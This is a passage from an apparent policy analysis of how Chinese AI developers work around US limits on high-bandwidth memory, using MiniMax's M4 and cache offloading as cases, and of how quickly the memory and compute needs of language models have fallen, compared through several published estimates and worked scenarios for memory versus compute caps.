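Independent evidence on M4's quality is thin. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reports that MiniMax's own evaluation put M4 first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 tests, but behind the best closed models from abroad. ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) reports that Vals AI, an independent evaluator, ranked it 15th of 45 models. A general ranking can't show whether the smaller cache or the early selection of blocks reduces accuracy on long texts, where MiniMax's earlier attempts to save cache failed.

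### What the throughput comparison measures

According to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, MiniMax claims that each Ascend 950DT produced 1,589 tokens per second in total while serving every user at 100 tokens per second. That is about 16 users per chip. MiniMax says this is three times the output of a GB300 running Kimi K3.1, a model from Moonshot AI, although the Ascend has half the GB300's HBM capacity and bandwidth and 13% of its processing power.

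The two set-ups that MiniMax compared differ in both model and chip. A GB300 running M4 might be much faster than either. MiniMax also measured M4 itself but took the Kimi figures from SemiAnalysis. ABC Color and 自由時報 both warn readers not to treat the result as a comparison of the chips.

The result also depends on the length of the texts, which can matter more than the hardware. The 128 GB card from the earlier example serves 58 users with 3,000-token conversations and produces about 1,700 tokens per second. With 30,000-token conversations, each user's cache takes up 10 GB, so only five users fit and the card produces about 150 tokens per second. Text length alone changes the output by a factor of eleven, more than the factor of three that MiniMax reports.

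The Ascend has about 13% of the GB300's processing power, but this is also less of a handicap than it appears, because decode depends mainly on memory, where the Ascend is behind by a factor of two. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so the Ascend's peak would be about 2,000 trillion. At two operations per active weight, M4's 1,589 tokens per second requires about 210 trillion operations per second, not counting attention, or roughly a tenth of that peak.

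So the comparison is weak evidence about Huawei's chips. It is somewhat better evidence that a company can serve a very large model at a useful speed on chips with half as much HBM as Nvidia's best chips, although that too relies on MiniMax's own measurements.

### Offloading without export controls

Companies with unrestricted access to HBM are also moving caches to drives. When Blocks and Files described Huawei's software in August 2025, the US companies VAST Data and WEKA already sold software that did the same job. Nvidia has since announced CMX, a storage system for KV caches that a group of servers shares. ScaleFlux attributes the demand to long texts, agents, idle sessions and requests that begin with the same text, all of which leave operators with more reusable cache than their HBM and ordinary memory can hold.

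HBM is expensive, so these companies have a reason to use less of it even when they can buy as much as they like. The drives in Kioxia's demonstration hold 82 times as much as the rack's HBM, but they have about 1/320 of its bandwidth, and Kioxia presents them as a layer of memory that supplements HBM. The demonstration was aimed at large databases, so it is better evidence about the hardware than about serving language models.

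Nvidia is also working on a weakness of drives that the simple formula leaves out. Drives reach their rated speed when they read long stretches of data, but sparse attention requests many small pieces. Normally, the server's main processor sets up each transfer. Nvidia's SCADA software lets the AI chip request pieces as small as 512 bytes directly. In August 2026, Nvidia launched an effort around SCADA with more than 40 other companies, according to TechRadar. Anything they publish or sell widely will also help developers under a memory cap, unless the cap covers storage too. The US limit of January 2026 counts DRAM bandwidth, which excludes flash memory.

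### Did the controls cause the workarounds?

In these cases, the HBM controls may have provoked the techniques that now weaken them. MiniMax says it designed M4 around the shortage, which directly supports this reading. China also has the substitutes for HBM that offloading needs. *Chinese makers of DRAM modules, SSDs have a serious advantage* (Shilov, 2026) reports that an executive at Silicon Motion, which makes drive controllers, believes state guidance has secured Chinese firms' local supply of ordinary memory and drives. DeepSeek has also published software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, so smaller companies don't have to write their own.

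The timing supports this reading less well. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024 and began storing caches on drives that August, months before the United States controlled HBM. Earlier controls on AI chips already constrained DeepSeek, but it had reasons to save memory before anyone restricted memory itself. US companies developed similar storage products without facing any restrictions. The controls have probably sped up this work in China and pushed it further, as with M4, but most of the methods would exist without them.

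Nobody can say how much the export controls sped up the adoption of offloading, because there is no comparable group of Chinese developers with unlimited HBM. American developers are a poor comparison because they have more money and more chips, and the leading ones publish little about how they serve their models. Chinese developers also didn't face a strict cap. Some used stockpiled HBM, bought H20s when the US government allowed it, or rented chips abroad.

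The companies that found the workarounds still complain about hardware, which could mean that the controls still work. MiniMax named HBM as its main constraint while presenting a model built to need less of it. Caixin notes that M4 appeared while investors were worried about a shortage of computing power for Chinese models. Global Times presents M4 as a success for Chinese technology, but also cites industry observers who say limited access to the best hardware remains a challenge. According to Mediasat, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea expects American models to extend their lead in 2027 and thinks chip shortages could squeeze out smaller companies such as MiniMax.

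These statements may exaggerate either the hardware shortage or a company's success in overcoming it. A company whose model trails its competitors may prefer to blame its hardware, and a publicly traded company benefits from announcing that it has overcome a shortage. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% the day after the release.

The two readings are compatible. An operator with plenty of HBM has much less reason to put an active user's cache on a drive, so heavy offloading is a sign that HBM is scarce. Offloading also lets the operator do more work with the same HBM, which weakens the limit. The cases support a modest version of both claims: Chinese developers get considerably more use out of each gigabyte of HBM than they would without offloading, and they would still be better off with more HBM.

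It is unclear how much of their remaining disadvantage comes from memory. The US controls restrict processors as well as HBM, and a shortage of HBM also limits how many chips Chinese manufacturers can build. M4 could therefore trail the best American models because of too little memory on each chip, too few chips, or too little computing power during training. Offloading mainly helps with the first problem, though it can also reduce the number of chips needed to serve a given number of users.

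Most of this evidence also concerns running models rather than training them. The published figures for M4, Huawei's cache manager and DeepSeek's stored caches are all for serving users. The closest MiniMax comes to training is its account of reinforcement learning. According to 自由時報, it trained separate specialist models on several computing clusters, then combined their skills in one model by distillation. Generating attempts during reinforcement learning is the same work as serving users, so a cache on drives could save HBM there too. Pretraining has no such cache. To move data out of HBM during pretraining, a developer would have to rely on the training methods described earlier, which no one has yet shown to work for a full frontier run.

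## How fast memory needs and compute needs have fallen

How quickly a memory cap weakens depends on both the size of the savings and the number of years they took. Researchers have measured several rates of decline for memory needs and several for compute needs, but for each rate they held something different constant, such as one token of text, a benchmark score or a model's skill at predicting words. The measured declines range from a factor of less than 2 per year to about 90, and much of that spread comes from what each researcher held constant and when the measurement starts.

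### Cache per token

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash needs 437 times less KV cache per token than the company's first model, not counting the fixed windows of recent tokens. The larger version of the first model, released in November 2023, had 95 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so at 16 bits each token took 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 bytes. Over those 34 months, the cache per token shrank by a factor of 8.6 a year, or 9.8 counting from the January 2024 paper on the first model.

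The published configurations of eight models show how uneven the fall was. These figures assume 16-bit numbers unless stated, leave out windows and fixed states, and treat every GPT-3 layer as keeping the whole text:

| Model | Released | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 4,718,592 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | July 2023 | 327,680 |
| DeepSeek's first model, 67 billion weights | November 2023 | 389,120 |
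| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 69,120 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 24,576 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | September 2025 | 85,888 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 6,880 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3,200 (890 as released) |

DeepSeek's cache shrank 5.6-fold in the first six months, when the company introduced latent attention. Over the next 16 months it grew by a quarter, because V3.2 added an indexer. It then shrank 12.5-fold with V4-Flash and another 7.7-fold with V4.1-Flash. A trend fitted in September 2025 would have shown the cache shrinking 2.3-fold a year, and one fitted a year later would have shown 8.6-fold. Neither rate is a good forecast, because DeepSeek made most of the progress in three jumps.

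The last jump was a factor of 437. Lower precision contributed a factor of 3.6, which can't be repeated, and design changes contributed a factor of 122. Without the change in precision, the yearly factor would be 5.4.

The choice of baseline matters even more. A 70-billion-weight model with the original transformer design of 2017, which shares no keys or values between heads, would need 2.6 MB per token, and Qwen3-Next needs about a hundredth of that. This gives a much slower rate than DeepSeek's:

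| Start | End | Total fall | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 design, 70 billion weights | Qwen3-Next, 2025 | 107 | 1.8 |
| 2017 design, 70 billion weights | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | 2,945 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | 5,302 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek's first model, 2023 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | 437 | 8.6 |

The first two rows start from a hypothetical model, because no language model in 2017 was anywhere near that size. They also include several years when few developers had much reason to shrink the cache, since models could process only short texts. The last row has the opposite bias, because it follows one company that worked on this problem harder than most and ends with that company's best result.

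Other developers have moved more slowly. Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model, needs 82,688 bytes per token including its indexer keys. This is about a quarter of what Llama 2 needed three years earlier, a reduction by a factor of about 1.6 a year. GLM-5 and LongCat-2.5 need slightly more than Mistral Large 4. DeepSeek is the better guide for a regulator who wants to know what is possible under a cap, but the typical large open model has improved at closer to the long-run rate.

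All these rates compare needs per token of text, and developers have used the savings to let models read more tokens. DeepSeek's first model accepted up to 4,096 tokens, so its cache never exceeded 1.6 GB per user. V4.1-Flash accepts up to a million tokens, which take up 0.9 GB. The maximum cache per user has therefore fallen by less than half.

### Bits per weight and the number of weights

In 2023, developers normally released models with 16-bit weights. By 2026, many released them at about 4 bits, which cut the memory needed for weights by a factor of up to 3.8, counting the block scales stored with them. The average reduction of about 1.6 times a year is a misleading guide to future savings, because another fourfold cut would leave one bit per weight, which seems too little to hold what current models store.

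Meanwhile, the largest models grew faster than their weights shrank:

| DeepSeek's largest model | Weights | Approximate bits per weight | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 67 billion | 16 | 134 GB |
| V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 4.25 | 850 GB |

(V4-Pro takes up somewhat more memory in practice, because only its expert weights are in 4 bits.) Open models grew partly because they were catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights in June 2023. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI never published a figure, but it suggests that the best closed models were already very large.

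Mixture-of-experts designs have reduced bandwidth needs. For a single user, DeepSeek's first model read all 134 GB of its weights to write one token. V4-Pro reads 26 GB and V4.1-Flash reads 8.5 GB. From the first model to V4.1-Flash, the amount read per token fell 16-fold in 34 months, or by a factor of 2.6 a year, even though V4.1-Flash stores more than twice as many bytes. These figures don't hold ability constant, and the later models are much more capable.

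### The densing law

To find out how many weights a fixed level of ability requires, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density:

density = weights a reference model would need for the same score ÷ weights the model actually has

A 4-billion-weight model that scores as well as an 8-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. The researchers calculated the numerator in three steps:

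1. They trained small reference models of 5 million to 800 million weights, each on several amounts of text, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on the benchmark answers from its size and its training text.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score, using larger open models as well, because the small ones could barely answer the questions.
3. For each released model, they ran both fits backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of weights, assuming that the reference model had trained on a trillion tokens.

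They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The highest density available at any given time grew by 0.7% a day, doubling every 3.3 months. In one example, MiniCPM's 2.4-billion-weight model came out four months after Mistral's 7-billion-weight model and matched it with 35% of the weights.

The November 2025 journal version of the Densing Law paper covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives the law's doubling time as 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of weights needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10.8 a year.

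This is the fastest published rate for the memory that weights take up, but there are several reasons to doubt that it applies broadly. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models. They also extrapolate from reference models with under a billion weights to models many times larger. Their group develops the MiniCPM models, which were among the densest at the time.

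The choice of benchmark matters because skills compress much better than facts. Li accepts the densing law for reasoning and following instructions, but his test of obscure facts found no significant gain per weight over time. In his account, better training frees some of the weights that handle skills and language but can't reduce the number needed to store facts. If he is right, the rate for a whole model would depend on what share of its weights store facts, and nobody has measured that share.

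Part of the gain also comes from training small models for longer. The reference model always gets a trillion tokens, while developers now train small models on many trillions, and the density calculation credits the resulting improvement to the weights. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their 2022 "Chinchilla" study, on how to divide compute between weights and text, show the cost:

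| | Weights | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 20 billion | 5 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Smaller model with the same predicted loss | 10 billion | 17.6 trillion | 10.6 × 10²³ |

The smaller model needs half the memory but 1.8 times the training compute. Its density is higher although no one has invented anything.

The law describes new models rather than compressed versions of existing ones. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned or distilled versions of a model usually had a lower density than the original. Someone with a large model therefore can't expect to shrink it tenfold in a year at equal quality, and has to wait for a developer to train a better small one.

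### What fits on one consumer chip

Epoch AI measured something closer to what a per-chip cap on capacity would do. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models that fit on a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has 32 GB of memory. The open models matched what had been the best performance 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, LG's 32-billion-weight EXAONE 4.0 appeared seven months after OpenAI's o1 and came close to it on three measures:

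| | o1, December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | 84 | 82 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 52 | 51 |

This comparison keeps memory fixed and measures time, so converting it to a yearly factor requires the closed model's size, which companies rarely publish. A rough estimate is possible for GPT-4. Google's Gemma 2, released a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, scored slightly higher than that version on both GPQA Diamond and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemma 2 has 27 billion weights, so if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion, the number of weights fell 67-fold in a year. That is far above the densing law's rate, but the estimate depends on an unconfirmed size for GPT-4, which may also have used its weights inefficiently.

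Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. For example, in August 2025 Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4.2 billion weights, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from ten months earlier. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77 and closer to the 50 scored by Claude 2.1, from 21 months earlier.

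Epoch AI's more recent figures are for open models of any size. *Open-weight models* reports that these lagged the best closed models by about three months on average in October 2025. The May 2026 update puts the average since January at four months. Many of these models need hundreds of gigabytes, so the update shows how quickly open developers catch up but is weak evidence of how quickly the same ability fits into less memory.

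### Training memory

For training, no measured trend comparable to the densing law seems to exist. Researchers report the largest model that a system can train on a given machine, but they use different chips, batch sizes and amounts of ordinary memory, so their results don't form a series.

The standard recipe with Adam needed 16 bytes per weight in 2019, and Muon, which DeepSeek used for V4, needs about 12. Bytes per weight therefore fell by a factor of roughly 1.04 a year over seven years.

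DeepSeek reduced the memory needed to train V4.1-Flash by changing the optimizer for the model's lookup tables, which hold 196 billion parameters. Adam would have kept two running averages for each parameter. The replacement keeps only one, which saves 784 GB at 32 bits, and rescales each update so that its rows and columns have similar sizes. DeepSeek reports that this optimizer also trains better than Adam.

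These counts are for one complete copy of the training state at a fixed model size. The memory for a training task could fall much faster with smaller models or offloading. A developer who can reach the same ability with half the weights also halves the training state, but the densing law already includes this saving. Offloading moves most of the training state out of HBM without reducing the total.

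### Training compute for a fixed level of word prediction

Researchers have studied compute for longer. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They used the models' published scores at predicting the next word to fit a formula in which performance depends on model size, training text and the year. They measure algorithmic progress as the effect of the year after accounting for size and text.

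According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). Policy documents still rely on this estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, gives a yearly factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. The compute needed for image recognition fell at a similar pace, halving every nine months.

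The main statistical problem is that newer models usually also had more compute, so a regression can't easily separate the two causes. The 2024 study put the total gain at roughly 22,000-fold. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this problem might reduce that gain by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly factor over 11 years from 2.5 to 2.0. Even a large error in the total changes the yearly factor only modestly, because the gain accumulated over so many years.

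### Compute for a fixed capability score

Word prediction is a poor measure of what current models can do, since developers put much of their effort into training that comes after it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in *C* − *D*, where *C* is the model's capability and *D* the benchmark's difficulty. They then chose the values that best fit all the results at once. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test.
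2. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, they fitted *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute. The slope *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms.
3. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

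Estimating *k* within model families avoids the problem of time and compute rising together, but only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The two older ones, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, give factors of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it change the factor a lot. If *b* still rose by 0.297, a *k* of 0.20 would give a factor of 4.4, and a *k* of 0.12 would give 12. The researchers trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to leave it out.

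When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Developers often try efficient methods on modest models first, so this group can improve faster than the most capable models.

A capability scale also reflects gains that don't come from training efficiency. Reasoning models score higher partly because they write thousands of tokens before answering. The method counts only training compute, so the extra compute used for each answer makes training look more efficient than it is.

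### Average models and the best small ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to explain each model's MMLU-Pro score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

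Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints of those periods are about 19.5 months apart, so this is a factor of about 3.5 per year. On a set of hard maths problems, the shared reduction was a factor of 11, or about 4.4 per year.

The differences between developers were larger than the progress they shared. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. Microsoft is known for small models trained partly on text that larger models generated, and its compute total excludes the compute used for those larger models. Even within one company, models near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom.

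Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute any model used to reach a fixed, low score. Among major developers, that minimum fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. With the same data and score as before, the yearly factor rises from 3.5 to 90 because this calculation follows the single most efficient model instead of the average one.

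Measures of this kind estimate "catch-up" progress, or how quickly compute needs fall for something an earlier model could already do. The highest well-known estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year, is also for catch-up progress. It comes from Scher's 2025 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites it for the upper end of a range of 3 to 60.

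Catch-up rates are higher for several reasons. The first developer to reach a level is usually in a hurry and may use more compute than necessary. Followers know the level can be reached, can choose designs that worked, and may train on a stronger model's answers. Picking the best of hundreds of small models also raises the measured rate, because it favours lucky results and models tuned to the benchmark. Catch-up is still the relevant kind of progress for a regulator who wants to keep a known ability out of reach, because a single efficient model can bring it within reach.

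Efficiency contributed much less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to high compute. Over the period they studied, the compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while the shared efficiency gain was only 7.5-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates so far express progress as a single factor that applies to training runs of all sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining small models with older methods. They changed one part at a time, such as the optimizer or the way a model encodes word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

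Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but combining the changes in one model saved only a factor of 7.9. Even with other innovations from the literature, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small runs, far below the estimated 22,000-fold gain.

Much of the rest came from the replacement of the LSTM, the leading language-model design before 2017, by the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run:

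| Comparison | Compute saved by the transformer |
|---|---|
| Easier loss target | 7.9 times |
| Harder loss target | 29 times |
| Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2017 | About 77 times |

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated to the compute of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes: the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla study's advice to train on more text for each weight. Developers made each change only once, but the measured gain kept growing afterwards because compute budgets rose about fourfold a year and larger runs benefited more from the same methods.

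The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Efficiency at the frontier appears to improve exponentially as budgets grow when the baseline is an LSTM, but the same series of models may show almost no progress when it is an early transformer. The experiments used models of at most 29 million weights, so the extrapolations are long, but the finding suggests that a developer with a small, fixed budget has gained much less than a factor of 3 a year from better pretraining methods.

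This seems to conflict with the catch-up estimates, which show the fastest progress among small models, but the two measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues varied the training method, held the text fixed and measured pretraining loss. The small models that did so well on benchmarks also had better data, more post-training and sometimes a stronger model to imitate. The experiment didn't measure gains from those sources.

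Cache savings also depend on scale. For example, the savings from linear attention depend on the text length a researcher chooses for the comparison.

### The rates side by side

| What fell | What stays constant | Period | Factor per year | Range or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, DeepSeek | One token of text | 2023–2026 | 8.6 | 5.4 without lower precision |
| Cache, typical large open models | One token of text | 2023–2026 | 1.6 | Few models compared |
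| Bits per weight | Nearly the same scores | 2023–2026 | 1.6 | A one-off saving |
| Weights read per token, DeepSeek | One user | 2023–2026 | 2.6 | Later model is more capable |
| Number of weights, Xiao and colleagues | Score on five benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 10.8 | No clear gain for facts |
| Training compute, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Word prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined capability score | To 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
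| Training compute, Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, average model | 2022–2025 | 3.5 | 4.4 for maths |
| Training compute, Scher | Ability already reached, catch-up | To 2025 | 16 to 60 | Favours the best small models |

The two largest memory rates and the largest compute rate all follow the best result available at each date. Rates that follow typical models are much lower in both columns. Comparing DeepSeek's 8.6 with the 2.7 for word prediction would mostly compare one company's best work with an average over hundreds of models, and would make memory needs appear to fall three times as fast as compute needs.

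The falling price of running models can't show whether memory needs or compute needs fell faster, because the price of writing a token depends on both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2025 estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given score by a factor of about 3 a year for open models, on top of a factor of 1.3 from cheaper hardware.

### Counting one saving twice

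Memory and compute needs often fall because of the same invention, namely a smaller model that does the same job. DeepSeek reports that before post-training, V4.1-Flash had knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities comparable to those of V4-Pro, the largest V4 model, which came out about five months earlier. (V4-Pro remained better on long documents.) The weights and activity of the two models give these savings:

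| | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4.25 bits | 850 GB | 293 GB | 2.9 times |
| Weights read to write one token | 26 GB | 8.5 GB | 3.1 times |
| Operations to write one token | 98 billion | 32 billion | 3.1 times |
| Operations in pretraining | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 times |

The savings in all four rows come from the same change, a model with about a third of the weights. The first two rows count as memory efficiency and the last two as compute efficiency, but the gains are not independent, so multiplying 2.9 by 2.2 would not show that a developer gained a factor of 6.4 under either cap. The saving in the first row also depends on which memory a cap counts. V4.1-Flash stores another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, in 8 bits. If the cap counts ordinary memory as well as HBM, the model needs 489 GB and the saving is only 1.7 times.

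The amount of training text determines how a fall in weights translates into compute. Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so at the densing law's yearly factor of 10.8:

| What happens to the training text | Fall in training compute |
|---|---|
| It shrinks in proportion to the weights | 117 times |
| It stays the same | 10.8 times |
| It grows by a factor of 3.6 | 3 times |
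| It grows by a factor of 10.8 | None |

The third row fits the middle of the compute estimates, so the densing law and a compute factor of about 3 can both be right if developers train their small models on several times more text, using compute to save memory. The reverse calculation estimates the memory saving from the compute saving. Under the Chinchilla study's advice, weights and text grow in proportion, so compute rises with the square of the number of weights. A threefold compute saving then divides the number of weights by √3, or about 1.7.

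Other savings reduce either memory or pretraining compute, but not both. Shrinking the cache or storing each weight in fewer bits reduces memory, while training the same model on half the text halves the compute. Savings from fewer bits per weight and from fewer weights multiply, because both shrink the same bytes, although heavily trained small models may lose more from rounding. The cache and the weights take up separate bytes, so the gigabytes saved on each are added instead. On the earlier 128 GB card, with 70 GB of weights and 58 GB of caches, shrinking the caches 8.6-fold would therefore reduce total memory use only 1.7-fold, to 77 GB.

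## Whether a fixed memory cap weakens faster than a fixed compute cap

Total memory falls only as fast as its parts allow. If weights take up a share w of the memory that a job needs and caches a share k, and developers shrink them by factors of a and b, then

total saving = 1 ÷ (w ÷ a + k ÷ b)

When weights and caches each take up half of the memory, a sixfold saving on caches cuts total memory use by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 6), or about 1.7. A comparison with compute caps therefore has to specify the job, because the job determines the share of memory that weights and caches each take up.

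### Three jobs over three years

The comparison below follows the 70-billion-weight example for three years under a cap written in late 2026. It holds the model's ability constant and assumes that:

- The training compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, close to the estimates for average models.
- Developers split this saving evenly between weights and training text, as the Chinchilla study's advice implies. The number of weights therefore falls by √3, or about 1.7, each year.
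- The cache per token falls threefold a year, which is between the 1.6 of typical large open models and DeepSeek's 8.6.
- Weights in use start at 4.25 bits and stay there, because there is little room below that. Caches start at 8 bits per number.
- Ten people use the model at once, with 100,000 tokens each in long-context use and 3,000 each in short-context use.
- Training starts with Muon's 12 bytes per weight and reaches 9 bytes with 8-bit momentum. Activations are left out.
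- The cap counts all memory, so offloading doesn't help.

| Job | Memory at the start | Memory after three years | Memory saving | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context use | 201 GB | 13 GB | 15 times | 1.4 to 11 times |
| Short-context use | 42 GB | 7.3 GB | 5.7 times | 4.2 to 5.4 times |
| Training | 840 GB | 121 GB | 6.9 times | 27 times |

For the two kinds of use, the compute saving is the reduction in operations needed to generate one token. The saving is at the low end of its range if attention takes as much arithmetic as before, and at the high end if attention's arithmetic shrinks as fast as the cache. Merging tokens shrinks both the arithmetic and the cache, while storing the cache in fewer bits shrinks only the cache.

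On these assumptions, the memory cap weakens faster than the compute cap in long-context use, at nearly the same speed in short-context use, and much more slowly in training. The memory cap's half-life is about 9 months in long-context use, 14 in short-context use and 13 in training, where the compute cap's half-life is 7.6 months.

Memory savings in long-context use also slow down over time. Caches fall from 81% of the memory at the start to 46% after three years, so total memory depends increasingly on the weights, which shrink more slowly. The yearly reduction factor drops from 2.6 in the first year to 2.3 in the third.

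How fast the cache shrinks and how developers use better algorithms are the two assumptions that matter most. If the cache shrinks only 1.6-fold a year, the long-context saving after three years is 4.3-fold instead of 15-fold. If it shrinks 5.4-fold a year, which is DeepSeek's rate without lower precision, the saving is about 25-fold. For training, if developers keep the amount of text constant and use the whole compute saving to make models smaller, the number of weights falls 27-fold. Training memory then falls 36-fold, and the memory cap weakens slightly faster than the compute cap.

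The densing law's factor of 10.8 a year would make memory caps weaken far faster in all three jobs, but that rate can't continue for three years on any task that requires broad knowledge. By then, a model with 56 million weights would have to match today's 70-billion-weight model, and at 2 bits of knowledge per weight, it could hold only 14 MB of facts. The law may still describe recent progress on benchmarks well.

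### What each technique does to each cap

In the next table, "weakens" means a developer can do more under the cap, and "tightens" means the technique uses up more of what the cap limits. The last three columns are for caps on a developer's total across all its chips.

| Technique | Capacity per chip | Total capacity | Total bandwidth | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | Weakens | No effect | No effect | No effect |
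| Offloading | Weakens if only HBM counts | Weakens if only HBM counts | No effect | No effect |
| Recomputing activations or caches | Weakens | Weakens | Little effect | Tightens |
| Keeping caches between requests | Tightens | Tightens | Little effect | Weakens |
| Low-bit weights and caches | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | No effect |
| Low-bit arithmetic | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Weakens only a TPP cap |
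| Latent attention | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Tightens |
| Sparse attention | Tightens slightly | Tightens slightly | Weakens | Weakens |
| Mixture of experts | Tightens | Tightens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Speculative decoding | Tightens slightly | Tightens slightly | Weakens | Tightens slightly |
| Fewer weights for the same ability | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single pass, so one read of its weights can produce several tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this triples the speed of decoding when bandwidth is the bottleneck, and makes whole requests 1.6 to 2 times as fast. The method requires some extra arithmetic, because the main model also checks predictions that turn out wrong.

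Low-bit arithmetic weakens a compute cap only if the cap is set in TPP, which allows more operations when the numbers are shorter. At the January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP, a chip can do about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 5,250 trillion 4-bit ones. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, counted the same at any bit length. A developer who switched to 4-bit arithmetic would finish such a run sooner but couldn't do any more operations. A memory cap in bytes weakens as a TPP cap does, because halving the bits per number doubles how many numbers fit.

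### Trading memory for arithmetic

The KV cache uses memory to save arithmetic. With its 33 GB cache, the 70-billion-weight example model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token after a 100,000-token document. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole document again for every token, which takes about 67,000 times as many operations.

Recomputation and latent attention save memory by doing more arithmetic. Under a compute cap, those extra operations could count toward the operator's limit.

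Epoch AI's model of a server rack shows how such exchanges work. The rack has 72 Nvidia chips and runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model whose 4-bit weights take up 500 GB. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Serving all of them takes this many milliseconds:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory traffic: 869 + 0.5 × B

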